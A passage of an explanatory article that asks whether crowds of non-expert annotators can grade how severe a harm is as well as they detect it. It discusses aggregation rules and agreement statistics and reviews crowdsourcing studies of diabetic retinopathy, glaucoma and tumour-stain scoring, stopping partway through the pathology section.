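# Can groups of non-experts grade how severe a harm is, or only whether it is present?

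## What is being compared when a crowd is checked against experts?

Machine-learning systems, and the tests that researchers run on them, depend on labels, which are judgements that people record about items such as X-rays, social-media posts or chatbot replies. When a judgement takes training, specialists are the obvious people to ask, but they are expensive and few. Many dataset builders therefore use non-expert annotators, people without professional training in the subject, usually recruited from an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The several annotators who label the same item are called "the crowd". The builder combines their answers into one label, which is called aggregation, and may check a sample of the results against an expert reference, the label that specialists gave to the same item.

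Some labels record only whether a harm is present. Others grade it on a scale such as none, mild, moderate, severe. The grade can matter a good deal. A hospital treats severe eye disease sooner than mild, and an AI company may want to block a chatbot's worst replies while letting borderline ones through. Untrained people may be able to spot a harm and still be poor judges of how bad it is. This is a plausible hypothesis, but some studies have found that crowds fail even at yes-or-no safety labels, and others that crowds reproduce graded scales fairly well.

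### Why buy labels from people who are not experts?

Cost is the usual reason for using a crowd instead of experts, but there are others. In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) point out that experts work from strict guidelines, which take a long time to write and do not carry over to other subjects, and that for some material no experts are available.

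The statistical case for using a crowd is that individual errors cancel out. If nine raters each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. With numerical ratings, the random error in the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so the mean of nine ratings has a third of the random error of a single rating. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (Braylan, Marabella and colleagues, 2023) states that the annotators must be independent, unbiased and uncorrelated. When most raters err in the same direction, averaging does not remove the error and may amplify it.

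In language research, the standard reference for comparing crowd labels with expert labels is Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*. They collected ten Mechanical Turk labels per item on five tasks that already had expert labels, choosing tasks they expected non-experts to pick up easily. In the three categorical tasks, workers decided whether one sentence follows from another, which of two events in a text came first, and which of three meanings "president" had in a passage. The majority vote matched the expert label 89.7, 94 and 99.4 per cent of the time, respectively. The crowd and experts differed on only one "president" example, where the expert label was wrong and the workers had voted nine to one for the right answer.

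The other two tasks used graded scales. Workers rated 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions and from −100 to 100 for overall tone, and they rated 30 pairs of words from 0 to 10 for similarity of meaning. For the headlines, the average of four workers' ratings correlated with expert ratings about as well as a single expert's ratings did. This is the source of the paper's figure of four non-experts per expert. Matching one expert took two workers for anger and nine for surprise, and ten were not enough for fear.

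Snow and colleagues scored the graded tasks only by correlation, which does not depend on the overall level of the ratings. If experts grade three items 0, 1 and 2 and the crowd grades them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though no grade matches. The paper is therefore good evidence that a crowd can put headlines in roughly the right order of emotional intensity, but it has no data on whether a crowd would assign the right grade to something that takes expertise to judge.

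Prices have risen too. Snow and colleagues paid $25.82 for 21,690 labels, about a tenth of a cent each. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), a study of how to judge answers composed from search results, 1,645 ratings on a four-point scale cost $204.75, or about twelve cents each, at an hourly wage of $13.40. At that rate, nine raters per item would cost more than a dollar.

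### Presence, kind and degree

Detection means deciding whether a disease, violation or harm is present. A category label names a kind, and the kinds have no order. A severity grade, or ordinal label, is a position on an ordered scale.

| | Medicine | Chatbot safety |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Does this photograph of a retina show diabetic eye disease? | Is this reply harmful? |
| Category label | Is this skin mark a mole, a wart or a melanoma? | Does the reply concern self-harm, hate or weapons? |
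| Severity grade | Is the eye disease absent, mild, moderate or severe? | Is the harm absent, mild, moderate or severe? |

An ordinal scale ranks its categories, but the size of the difference between them is unknown, so the step from mild to moderate need not equal the step from moderate to severe (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*). Mistakes on such a scale also vary in size, and small ones are much more common. For example, *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015) notes that a radiologist reading mammograms may well rate a possible malignancy as a definite one, but is less likely to rate a scan without cancer as malignant.

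Severity can be treated as a continuous quantity that each rater divides into grades at levels called cut points. A four-grade scale has three cut points and a yes-or-no label has one, so a crowd and a panel of experts have more places to differ when they grade. But the cut point of a yes-or-no label can be anywhere on the scale. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, analyse eye examinations of dogs before breeding, in which unaffected, mild and moderate cases all count as "yes, breed" and only severe cases as "no". That label looks like a test of whether disease is present, but it requires a judgement of severity. "Harmful" can work the same way for a rater who reserves the word for serious cases.

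### Nine answers, one label

Nine people grade a chatbot's reply from 0 (no harm) to 3 (severe harm). Their answers are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3.

A majority vote takes the answer that more than half the raters gave. Eight of the nine raters chose a grade above 0, so the reply is clearly harmful by that rule, but no single grade has a majority. The most common grade (the mode) is 3, with four votes. The median, the middle grade when all nine are put in order, is 2. The mean is 17 divided by 9, or about 1.9. Whether the reply is labeled moderate or severe therefore depends on which rule the dataset builder picked.

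One person's answer can also change the grade considerably. If one of the people who answered 3 had answered 1, the detection vote would still be eight to one, but the most common grade would fall from 3 to 1 and the median from 2 to 1. The mean would fall only from 1.9 to 1.7.

Geijer and colleagues accept the mode and the median for ordinal data but reject the mean because it assumes equal steps. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, argue that the mean is often more useful in practice, even where it is not theoretically valid. In their example, one statement gets four votes for "pants on fire" and six for "false" on a scale of truthfulness, while another gets six for "false" and four for "true". Both have the same mode and the same median, although the first plainly deserves the lower grade.

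All of these rules count every rater equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate each rater's error rates from the answers alone, without any known correct labels. Their method alternates between estimating the true labels from the weighted votes and using those estimates to update the error rates. This can overturn a majority. In a worked example from Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, two of three raters choose option 1, yet the estimated probability of option 2 is 0.89, because option 2 is four times as common in the data and the dissenter is the most accurate of the three. In practice the gain may be small. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, cite earlier work in which many advanced aggregation methods did no better than a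 plain majority vote on datasets with plenty of labels per item.

### How to read the scores

A small hypothetical case from Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, can illustrate several of the definitions. Two obstetricians, A and C, each classify the same 20 fetal heart rate recordings as normal or abnormal. They agree that 6 are abnormal and 11 are normal. C calls the other 3 abnormal, while A calls them normal.

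Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that a rater catches, and specificity is the share of truly negative items that a rater correctly clears. If C's labels were the reference, A would have caught 6 of 9 abnormal recordings, a sensitivity of 0.67, and cleared all 11 normal ones, a specificity of 1. The two measures can also differ widely in crowd data. In one set of bird photographs that Burrell and Schoenebeck examined, the typical worker's accuracy differed by 41 percentage points between pictures with the bird and pictures without it.

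AUC applies when each item has a score, such as the crowd's mean grade. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0.90 means the positive item scores higher in nine out of ten such pairs. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a full grade to every score would leave it unchanged.

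Kappa corrects agreement for luck. A and C agree on 17 of 20 recordings, or 85 per cent. But A calls 30 per cent of them abnormal and C 45 per cent, and two people with those habits would agree on 52 per cent by chance alone. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

Vanbelle and colleagues recommend interpreting the agreement coefficient in terms of disagreement. A coefficient of 0.69 means the pair disagree 31 per cent as often as they would by chance.

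Weighted kappa accounts for the size of a disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 3, a difference of one grade counts as a third of the worst possible disagreement under linear weights and as a ninth under quadratic weights. A weighted kappa of 0.80 means the weighted disagreement is a fifth of what chance would produce. Quadratic weights tend to give higher values, which is why *Automatic evaluation of degree of cleanliness in capsule endoscopy* uses linear ones. For the same reason, weighted kappas from two studies are hard to compare unless both use the same weights.

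Krippendorff's alpha similarly measures agreement, and it works with any number of raters, any type of scale and incomplete data. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) illustrates it with five observers who graded newspaper articles from 0 to 3. Alpha is 0.76 if the calculation takes the order of the grades into account and 0.48 if it treats them as unordered categories. Krippendorff's customary standard, quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*, is at least 0.800, or at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions, so 0.76 supports only tentative conclusions.

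It is therefore risky to treat a difference between kappa for detection and kappa for severity as a difference in skill. Kappa tends to fall as the number of categories rises, as *The clubfoot assessment protocol (CAP)* notes. It also falls when one answer is rare. In Kowalska and colleagues' data, two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly every eye passed. When the researchers adjusted the figures so that about half the eyes passed, while keeping the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

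### A crowd can be consistent and wrong

The same statistics can describe how well raters agree with one another or how well they agree with experts. Passonneau and Carpenter argue that high agreement among annotators is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. For example, two people who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly. One of the two authors had also helped build a collection of texts in which annotators marked the names, and the annotators tended to miss the same difficult ones. Similarly, if a crowd graded every moderate harm as mild, its members would agree closely with one another but be wrong about those harms.

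Roitero and colleagues had crowds judge 180 statements by politicians, with ten workers per statement on each of three scales. The workers agreed poorly with one another, yet their combined grades correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers after the researchers merged neighbouring levels of truthfulness. Merging does not reliably help, though. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that it only slightly improved some of the correlations. Sometimes researchers respond to low agreement by relying on experts instead. In *Discourse Coherence in the Wild* (2018), where people graded how coherent a text was, agreement (weighted kappa) was between 0.06 and 0.08 among untrained raters and between 0.18 and 0.39 among experts, and the researchers used the experts' consensus for evaluation. The experts' agreement was also low, so a reference based on their grades is open to doubt.

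### The study that would answer the question

A direct test of whether crowds fall further short of experts at grading severity than at detecting harm would give the same raters both tasks on the same items. Each rater would grade every item on the full scale and, some weeks apart and in random order, answer yes-or-no questions about it: is there any harm, and is it at least moderate? Several specialists would grade the same items independently, to show how closely they agree with one another on presence and on grade. The researchers would measure the crowd's shortfall on each task from the level specialists reach on that task, then compare the two shortfalls. They would also need to report how often the crowd gives the exact grade and whether its errors are too high or too low, since neither correlation nor AUC can show that a crowd grades everything too low. A larger shortfall on severity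 would support the hypothesis that non-experts have particular difficulty with grading, while equal shortfalls would suggest that severity is harder for everybody.

The closest design comes from research on search engines. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) describes crowd judgements of the same 4,269 topic-document pairs on scales of two, four and 101 levels. Experts gave yes-or-no labels to 91 per cent of the pairs and four-level grades to 19 per cent. However, different workers used each scale, and they were judging relevance to a search, where a wrong grade does little harm. Roitero and colleagues also had each worker use only one scale, and the coarsest of their three scales had three levels, so their data contain no yes-or-no labels to compare.

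## Can untrained raters grade diabetic eye disease as well as they detect it?

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is a leading cause of vision loss in working-age adults and often causes no symptoms at first, so health services screen for it by photographing the retina. The study closest to the ideal test had untrained workers both detect and grade the disease in the same photographs.

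According to *HierarchiRetina* (2026), trained graders typically decide first whether any retinopathy is present and then look for the lesions that define the grade. These include microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels), haemorrhages and hard exudates (yellowish deposits). An untrained person might manage the first step by noticing that an eye looks different from a healthy one. The second step requires knowing what each lesion is and how much it counts towards the grade. For example, the new blood vessels that grow on the retina in the most severe form of the disease can be harder to see than the yellow deposits of a milder case.

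### Nineteen photographs on three scales

For *Rapid Grading of Fundus Photographs for Diabetic Retinopathy Using Crowdsourcing* (2014), Brady, Villanti and colleagues posted 19 retinal photographs on Mechanical Turk. Two retinal surgeons had already graded the photographs on the scale of the UK's national screening programme, settling disagreements by discussion. They judged seven eyes normal, four mild, two moderate and six severe. For the workers, the researchers replaced the clinical terms "background", "preproliferative" and "proliferative" with "mild", "moderate" and "severe".

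Each worker received ten cents to rate a photograph shown beside six annotated examples: one normal, one mild, one moderate and three severe. In the first batch, ten workers rated each photograph as normal or abnormal. In the second, workers chose among normal, mild to moderate, and severe, and in the third they used all four grades. Each batch produced 230 answers, including those for four photographs that appeared twice. The crowd's grade for each photograph was the most common answer.

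| | Two options | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers that were right | 81.3% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| Photographs the crowd got right | 17 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 11 of 19 |
| Crowd's sensitivity for any disease | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Crowd's specificity for any disease | 71.4% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Average time per photograph | 25 seconds | 51 seconds | 55 seconds |

When choosing between normal and diseased, the crowd flagged all 12 diseased eyes and wrongly flagged two of the seven normal ones. When choosing among normal, mild, moderate and severe, it again flagged every diseased eye and wrongly flagged no normal ones, but it graded only 4 of the 12 diseased eyes correctly. It called three of the four mild eyes moderate and the other severe. Of the six severe eyes, it graded three correctly, called two moderate and called one mild, the only eye it graded mild. Six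 of the eight wrong grades were off by one step and two were off by two.

The results for individual workers are just as uneven. Averaged over the 12 diseased eyes, about 35 per cent of workers chose the surgeons' exact grade, close to the 33 per cent expected from someone who always recognised disease but picked one of the three abnormal grades at random. The workers were clearly not picking at random, though, because all of them graded one severe eye correctly and 95 per cent were right about one of the moderate eyes. For eight of the 12 eyes, no more than one worker in five was right, and the crowd's grade was wrong. Calling every diseased eye severe would have produced six correct grades, compared with the crowd's four.

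Brady and colleagues list image 8 as normal in the two- and four-option results but as severe in the three-option results. "Severe" is probably an error, because the reported specificity of 71.4 per cent is five out of seven, and there are seven normal eyes only if image 8 is counted as normal. The crowd called it mild to moderate, which is wrong either way, so the score of 12 out of 19 doesn't change. The 64.4 per cent figure for individual answers could change by a few percentage points at most.

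### Would a bigger crowd have done better?

Ten raters might have been too few, so in the second phase of the study Brady and colleagues chose one typical photograph for each of the four grades and collected 500 ratings of each photograph. They then drew random groups of up to 50 workers, with 50 draws at each group size, and calculated how well each group matched the surgeons.

AUC reached 0.98 for detecting disease but was 0.63, not far above chance, for grading its severity. Both usually levelled off between seven and ten raters, so the small crowds in the first phase do not explain the poor grading of severity. The workers identified the moderate eye fairly well (0.85), the severe one less well (0.73) and the mild one hardly at all (0.57). Brady and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to rate every abnormal eye as moderate. A rater who does this grades the moderate eye correctly even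 without being able to tell it from the other two.

Five hundred ratings measure the crowd's opinion of a photograph very precisely, but there was only one photograph per grade, and the crowd might have graded another mild eye more or less accurately. The tendency to grade towards the middle was also weaker in the first phase, where the crowd called six of the diseased eyes moderate and five severe. In both phases, the crowd failed to recognise mild disease as mild.

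### Better examples and stricter selection

In the third phase, Brady and colleagues tried to improve the four-option grading in three more batches of the same 19 photographs. They first revised the training material. Some workers had mistaken the choroidal vessels, which are normal and lie behind the retina, for signs of disease, so they added a second normal example. They also explained that a single microaneurysm makes an eye abnormal and that an eye can be moderate or severe without hard exudates, and they let workers enlarge the photograph. They kept these changes for the next batch and admitted only workers with at least 500 approved tasks and a 99 per cent approval rate. For the last batch, they hired workers with Amazon's "Photo Moderation Master" title, at 15 cents per photograph.

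| Four-option batch | Right by the mean | Right by the most common grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 of 19 | 11 of 19 |
| Better training examples | 4 of 19 | 8 of 19 |
| Stricter approval record | 10 of 19 | 11 of 19 |
| Photo Moderation Masters | 7 of 19 | 11 of 19 |

The paper's abstract reports that accuracy rose from 26.3 to 52.6 per cent, which is true when the workers' grades are averaged and rounded to the nearest grade. When the most common grade is used instead, accuracy started at 57.9 per cent, fell to 42.1 per cent with the better examples, then returned to 57.9 per cent and never went higher. Even at its best, averaging graded one fewer photograph correctly than using the most common grade had at the start.

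Averaging does badly here because the scale has ends. Suppose seven workers call an eye normal (0) and three call it moderate (2). The most common answer is normal, but the mean is 0.6, which rounds to mild. Mistakes about a normal eye can only raise its mean, and mistakes about a severe eye can only lower it. A single worker can also skew the mean. In the batch with better training examples, one person gave systematically higher grades, and when the researchers removed that person's answers, the number of photographs graded correctly by the mean doubled from 4 to 8. Brady and colleagues conclude that the most common grade is generally the better rule.

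The doubling reported in the abstract is therefore weak evidence that a crowd can learn to grade retinopathy. More careful workers may have given fewer stray answers, to which the mean is sensitive, without getting better at telling mild disease from moderate. The training was also very light, just a few captions that workers could read while rating, so we can infer little from this revision's failure about what an hour of instruction might achieve.

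### Is a four-way choice simply a harder test?

A fall in accuracy from 81.3 to 50.9 per cent looks dramatic, but part of it is arithmetic. Guessing is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. Suppose a rater knows the answer for a share *p* of the photographs and guesses evenly among *k* options for the rest. The rater's accuracy is then *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*, and solving for *p* gives

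*p* = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

This comes to about 0.63 for two options, 0.47 for three and 0.35 for four. The gap between two and four options shrinks only from 30 points to 28, so guessing explains very little of it.

The correction is weak because the photographs were not evenly spread over the grades. Twelve of the 19 eyes were diseased, so a worker who always answered "abnormal" would be right 63 per cent of the time. With three or four options, the best constant answer is "normal", which is right 37 per cent of the time. If these figures replace 1/*k* in the formula, the results are about 0.49, 0.44 and 0.22 for two, three and four options. By this measure, workers' scores fell little when they had to separate severe disease from the rest, and a great deal when they had to separate mild from moderate as well. Scores drop overall under both corrections, but the size of the drop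 at each step depends on the baseline.

Workers may also have graded poorly because they took less care over the longer task. The payment stayed at ten cents while the time per photograph more than doubled, so the effective hourly wage fell from $14.31 with two options to $6.60 with four. One way to check this is to count mild, moderate and severe grades all as "abnormal". Individual workers in the four-option batch then have a sensitivity of 96.3 per cent and a specificity of 66.7 per cent, compared with 93.6 and 67.8 per cent for workers who answered the yes-or-no question directly. Carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation, because the workers who graded poorly still detected disease about as well as the others. Their grades could also be converted into yes-or-no labels about as accurate as direct answers, though grading took longer.

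The small number of photographs is a more serious limitation. The crowd was right in the two-option batch but wrong in the four-option batch on eight photographs, and the reverse on two. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. The crowd detected disease in all twelve diseased eyes, but that result is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 74 per cent.

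Brady and colleagues acknowledge that they chose high-quality photographs showing the key signs of the disease, and that ordinary screening would include more normal eyes and subtler cases. Detection was no longer near-perfect on a larger set of 1,200 photographs. Brady, Mudie and colleagues (2017) found in *Improving Consensus Scoring of Crowdsourced Data Using the Rasch Model* that a majority vote of ten workers had a sensitivity and a specificity of 75.5 per cent each.

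### Professionals lose accuracy too

The 2014 study gives no figure for how well trained people do on the same two tasks, because the two surgeons agreed on a single grade for each eye and the paper does not report how often they initially disagreed.

*Examining the Visual Search Behaviour of Experts* (2025), a later experiment with 23 optometrists and ophthalmologists, can serve as a rough substitute. All eight ophthalmologists had specialist training in retinal disease. Participants' responses matched the exact grade recorded in the dataset 64.8 per cent of the time, and were correct about whether the eye needed referral to a specialist 86.3 per cent of the time. Participants had the most trouble with moderate disease, where only 37.5 per cent of responses matched the recorded grade.

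Correcting for guessing makes the two groups easier to compare. After the correction, the professionals scored 0.73 on referral and 0.56 on the exact grade, assuming they chose from the usual five grades. The untrained workers scored 0.63 on detection and 0.35 on choosing among four grades. They were therefore about 0.10 behind on the yes-or-no task and about 0.21 behind on grading.

The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the comparison is loose. The professionals graded different photographs, used a finer scale, and answered a different yes-or-no question. They judged whether the disease was referable, which normally means at least moderate, while Brady and colleagues' workers judged whether there was any disease at all. We can be more confident that a good part of the crowd's drop in accuracy comes from the task, because even specialists are much less accurate when they must name the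 grade.

### Mild disease is hard to detect in the first place

In the 2014 study, the crowd detected mild disease as easily as severe disease. When workers had only two options, an average of 94 per cent called eyes with mild disease abnormal, and 92 per cent did so for eyes with severe disease. This result is unusual; *Crowdsourcing as a Novel Technique for Retinal Fundus Photography Classification* (Mitry, Peto and colleagues, 2013) had reported a large difference in detection between the two.

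They used 100 photographs from a British population study. A panel of two clinicians and two senior graders had chosen 30 normal eyes, 60 with a subtle abnormality such as small dot haemorrhages or fine changes in pigment, and 10 with gross abnormalities such as large haemorrhages or scarring. Diabetic retinopathy was only one of the conditions present. Twenty workers looked at each photograph, decided whether it differed from two normal examples and, if so, chose a description of the difference from a menu. The researchers ran four versions of the task, with different payments and experience requirements, and then repeated all four.

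Over the eight runs, individual workers' sensitivity was between 96 and 99 per cent for severe abnormality and between 61 and 79 per cent for mild abnormality. A majority vote caught every severely abnormal eye in every run, but between 58 and 96 per cent of the mildly abnormal ones. The 96 per cent came from the run with the most experienced workers, where the majority also called half of the normal eyes abnormal. These workers had evidently lowered their threshold for calling an eye abnormal, which caught more mild disease but raised more false alarms. Their AUC was the lowest in both rounds.

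How well a crowd detects disease depends heavily on how severe the disease is. Equally skilled workers will seem better at detection when a dataset has many severe cases than when it has many borderline ones. Half of the diseased eyes in Brady and colleagues' set were severe cases, and the mild cases must have been fairly conspicuous, since nearly everyone noticed them. With photographs showing subtler disease, detection would have been worse, and the gap between detection and grading would probably have been smaller.

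The workers' yes-or-no answers in Mitry and colleagues' study contain some information about severity, although the study did not score workers on it. In every run, the share of workers who answered "abnormal" rose from normal to mild to severe eyes. With 20 workers per photograph, that share could serve as a crude severity score. In Brady and colleagues' data, however, severe eyes drew slightly fewer "abnormal" answers than mild ones.

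The difference may be due to how severity was defined. In the 2013 study, a severe eye was one with gross changes, so severity roughly meant how noticeable the changes were. On the diabetic retinopathy scale, severity depends on which lesions are present, and an untrained person has no way of knowing that a faint tangle of new vessels is more severe than a bright patch of yellow deposits. If this explanation is right, untrained raters fail when the order of the grades depends on medical knowledge, not at grading in general.

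### A yes-or-no question that crowds got wrong

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and the damage is visible in photographs of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Mitry, Peto and colleagues (2015), in *Crowdsourcing as a Screening Tool to Detect Clinical Features*, showed workers 127 discs, of which trained graders had judged 54 abnormal and 73 normal. After reading an illustrated description, the workers decided whether each disc had a thinned or notched rim or a haemorrhage at its edge that would warrant a visit to a specialist. Twenty workers judged each disc, and the researchers ran the task four times.

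Individual workers had a sensitivity of 84 to 89 per cent but a specificity of only 36 to 44 per cent, with an AUC between 0.62 and 0.64. The majority vote identified every abnormal disc as abnormal, but only 8 to 36 per cent of normal discs as normal. Using twenty raters per disc did not help, because most workers made the same mistake. Requiring some experience on Mechanical Turk made no reliable difference either.

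The glaucoma AUCs are not comparable with the 0.98 from Brady and colleagues' second phase, because that figure describes groups of workers. When every score is a single yes or no, AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and that average matches the glaucoma figures. For individual workers in Brady and colleagues' two-option batch, the average is 0.81. The glaucoma result of 0.63 is still much worse, but the gap is smaller than it would be from 0.98.

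The workers failed partly because they called discs abnormal too readily. In each run, at least 60 per cent of workers flagged each abnormal disc, so requiring a 60 per cent vote instead of a bare majority might have cleared more of the normal discs without missing a diseased one. Mitry and colleagues suggest that future instructions should describe more of the range of normal appearances, since theirs concentrated on the signs of damage. Someone who has read a list of suspicious features but seen few healthy discs may well find something suspicious in most healthy discs.

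The task is also hard for trained people. Mitry and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.80 for general ophthalmologists, higher figures for specialists, and reports of poor agreement among graders. *AI outperforms human graders at spotting glaucoma from eye photos* (Harp, 2026) describes a British screening study in which a machine-learning model identified glaucoma risk far more accurately than trained human graders.

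The glaucoma study is a clear counterexample to the idea that detection is the easy part. The crowd failed even though it had only two labels to choose from and no severity scale. Every eye has an optic disc, and the signs of glaucoma are differences of degree in it, so deciding whether a disc is abnormal means deciding how thin its rim can be before it counts as damaged. The veterinary examinations in which "no" meant only severe disease were similar in this respect.

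### When severity is something a person can measure

In *Crowdsourcing to Evaluate Fundus Photographs for the Presence of Glaucoma*, Wang, Mudie and colleagues (2017) had ten workers assess each of 60 photographs. The workers judged whether glaucoma was present, yes or no, and estimated the vertical cup-to-disc ratio, which is the height of the pale hollow at the centre of the optic disc divided by the height of the whole disc. The ratio tends to rise as glaucoma destroys nerve fibres.

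When workers saw only annotated examples, the crowd was right about glaucoma in 50 per cent of the photographs, with an AUC of 0.75. Other workers first went through a 26-slide presentation and passed a quiz, which raised accuracy to 66.7 per cent and AUC to 0.86. After a ten-minute video and a quiz, accuracy was 63.3 per cent and AUC 0.89. The video group ranked the eyes slightly better than the slide group but put slightly fewer of them in the right category, although with 60 photographs neither difference means much. Both groups had a high AUC for an accuracy of about two thirds, as one would expect from people who can tell fairly well which optic discs look worse but are unsure where disease begins.

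The crowd's estimates of the cup-to-disc ratio correlated with the experts', and the average difference was only 0.02. An average difference that small rules out a consistent bias up or down, but not large errors on individual eyes. Untrained people struggled to say whether an eye had glaucoma, yet they gave reasonable values on a continuous scale that bears directly on its severity, which is the reverse of what Brady and colleagues found. They could see the two heights and compare them without knowing what the ratio meant.

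Results were similar for the extent of visible damage. Mitry, Zutis and colleagues (2016) reused the 100 photographs from 2013 in *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images*. They built a website where workers first labelled each eye healthy or unhealthy and then drew rectangles around anything abnormal. Workers practised on 16 photographs, with feedback based on a senior grader's markings, and then judged the other 84. One group had to score at least 80 per cent on the practice set before starting, and another included only workers with Amazon's "Masters" title.

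The researchers combined the markings by treating a point in the photograph as abnormal if at least a quarter of the workers had enclosed it. The overlap with an expert's markings was moderate, at about 0.59 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), though rectangles fit irregular patches poorly. Specialists' markings vary too. *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* describes retina specialists who could almost be told apart by their styles of marking. The total area that the crowd marked in an eye corresponded more closely to the expert's, with a correlation of 0.87 for all workers together, 0.97 for ordinary workers and, oddly, only 0.70 for those with the Masters title.

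A correlation of 0.97 means that the crowd ranked the eyes from least to most visibly damaged in nearly the same order as the expert. As with Snow and colleagues' headlines, it doesn't show whether the crowd's values were too high or too low overall. The marked area is also not the same as a clinical grade. The grades for these photographs did depend partly on extent, since haemorrhages in more than two quarters of the retina made an eye severely abnormal and haemorrhages in two or fewer made it mildly abnormal. But the researchers did not test whether the marked area could separate the mild eyes from the severe ones. It might not, because in diabetic retinopathy a small area of new vessels can matter more than a large area of deposits.

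The 2016 study is less convincing on the benefit of practice. Mitry and colleagues report an AUC of 0.93 for distinguishing healthy from unhealthy eyes, compare it with values of about 0.70 to 0.78 for the same photographs in 2013, and suggest that a little extra training made the difference. But the 2013 values match the average of sensitivity and specificity for individual answers. In 2016, individual sensitivity of 87 per cent and specificity of 71 per cent average 0.79, so the 0.93 presumably comes from workers' combined votes. That 0.79 is within the range of 0.67 to 0.81 from the eight runs in 2013. Compulsory practice also made workers more likely to report disease, and the majority vote in that group correctly identified only 62.5 per cent of the normal eyes, against at least 90 per cent in the other groups.

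Raters without medical training can also judge how good a photograph is. In the 2022 pilot study *The assessment of fundus image quality labeling reliability among graders*, people with and without a medical background graded the quality of retinal photographs on an ordered scale. Weighted kappa was 0.59 with four categories and 0.67 with three, and the researchers concluded that such grading does not necessarily require medical training as long as the scale is simple. Again, a person can see that a photograph is blurred or badly lit without knowing any medicine.

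### What later projects ask of a crowd

The later projects have mostly avoided asking untrained people for a clinical grade, and none appears to have repeated the 2014 comparison of two, three and four options on a larger set of retinal photographs. Brady and colleagues had already proposed having the crowd screen out most of the normal eyes and skilled graders decide how severe the remaining cases were.

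Brady's group later tried this division with trachoma, an infection that scars the inside of the eyelid. In *A Virtual Reading Center Model Using Crowdsourcing to Grade Photographs for Trachoma*, the crowd was not accurate enough to classify the eyelid photographs by itself where the disease was rare. But it flagged only 205 of 1,150 photographs as possible cases, so a skilled grader had to read fewer than a fifth of them. Such a system depends on the crowd's sensitivity, because skilled graders can correct a false alarm but never see a case the crowd missed.

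Volunteers on Zooniverse, a website where members of the public help with research, marked individual lesions in photographs from EyePACS, a large collection of retinal images. The project's organisers did not need them to grade the disease because, according to Zooniverse, every photograph already had a professional label for its stage. Those labels did not give the position of each lesion. According to Zooniverse's *Eye for Diabetes Statistics* (2019), the volunteers finished marking red lesions in 5,759 photographs, each of which stayed in circulation until ten people had marked it.

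Professional stage labels can also be wrong. Zacharowicz, Men and colleagues, who train AI models to grade retinopathy, describe the labels in public collections of retinal photographs as "often inconsistent, noisy, or simply wrong" (*Multisource domain training with retinal expert-in-the-loop*). They add that these errors can limit a model's performance when it has to assign the exact stage rather than only detect disease. If a crowd's grades differ from such labels, the error may therefore be in the labels.

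## Does the same gap appear for tumour staining and surgical skill?

Untrained workers struggled to grade diabetic eye disease but did better with eye features they could measure by sight. Scoring tumour samples is a further test of this pattern, because it requires medical knowledge mainly for the yes-or-no step, while the graded steps are largely about colour.

Pathologists use immunohistochemistry to see how much of a particular protein a tumour contains. They treat a thin slice of tissue with an antibody that binds to the protein, and a dye then turns the cells containing it brown, while other cells look blue. Large research projects do this with thousands of tissue cores, each about 0.6 mm across, and someone has to score every core.

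The scorer first decides whether the core contains any cancer cells, because stained normal cells don't count. If it does, the scorer estimates what share of the cancer cells is stained and whether the colour is weak, moderate or strong. The Allred score adds a grade from 0 to 5 for the share and a grade from 0 to 3 for the intensity, so it runs from 0 to 8. The H-score multiplies the percentage of stained cells by their intensity and runs from 0 to 300.

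### Finding the cancer and scoring the stain

The largest test with volunteers was Cell Slider, a website that asked the public to score breast-cancer cores stained for the oestrogen receptor. *Crowdsourcing the General Public for Large Scale Molecular Pathology Studies in Cancer* (Candido dos Reis, Lynn and colleagues, 2015) reports that 98,293 people took part. They had only a brief tutorial and typically scored six image pieces each. A pathologist had already scored 3,082 of the cores and found cancer cells in 2,138 of them.

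The crowd found cancer in 99 per cent of the cores that had it, but also in 69 per cent of those that did not. This was partly because of how the researchers combined the answers. They had cut each core into 12 pieces, and they counted a core as positive if the crowd's total across all 12 was one cancer cell or more. If the crowd wrongly saw cancer in one piece out of eleven, and these errors were independent, only about 32 per cent of cancer-free cores would be classified as negative. When the researchers required at least ten cells, specificity rose from 31 to 77 per cent while sensitivity fell only to 97 per cent. The AUC of 0.95 also indicates that the crowd's counts separated the two kinds of core well with a suitable threshold.

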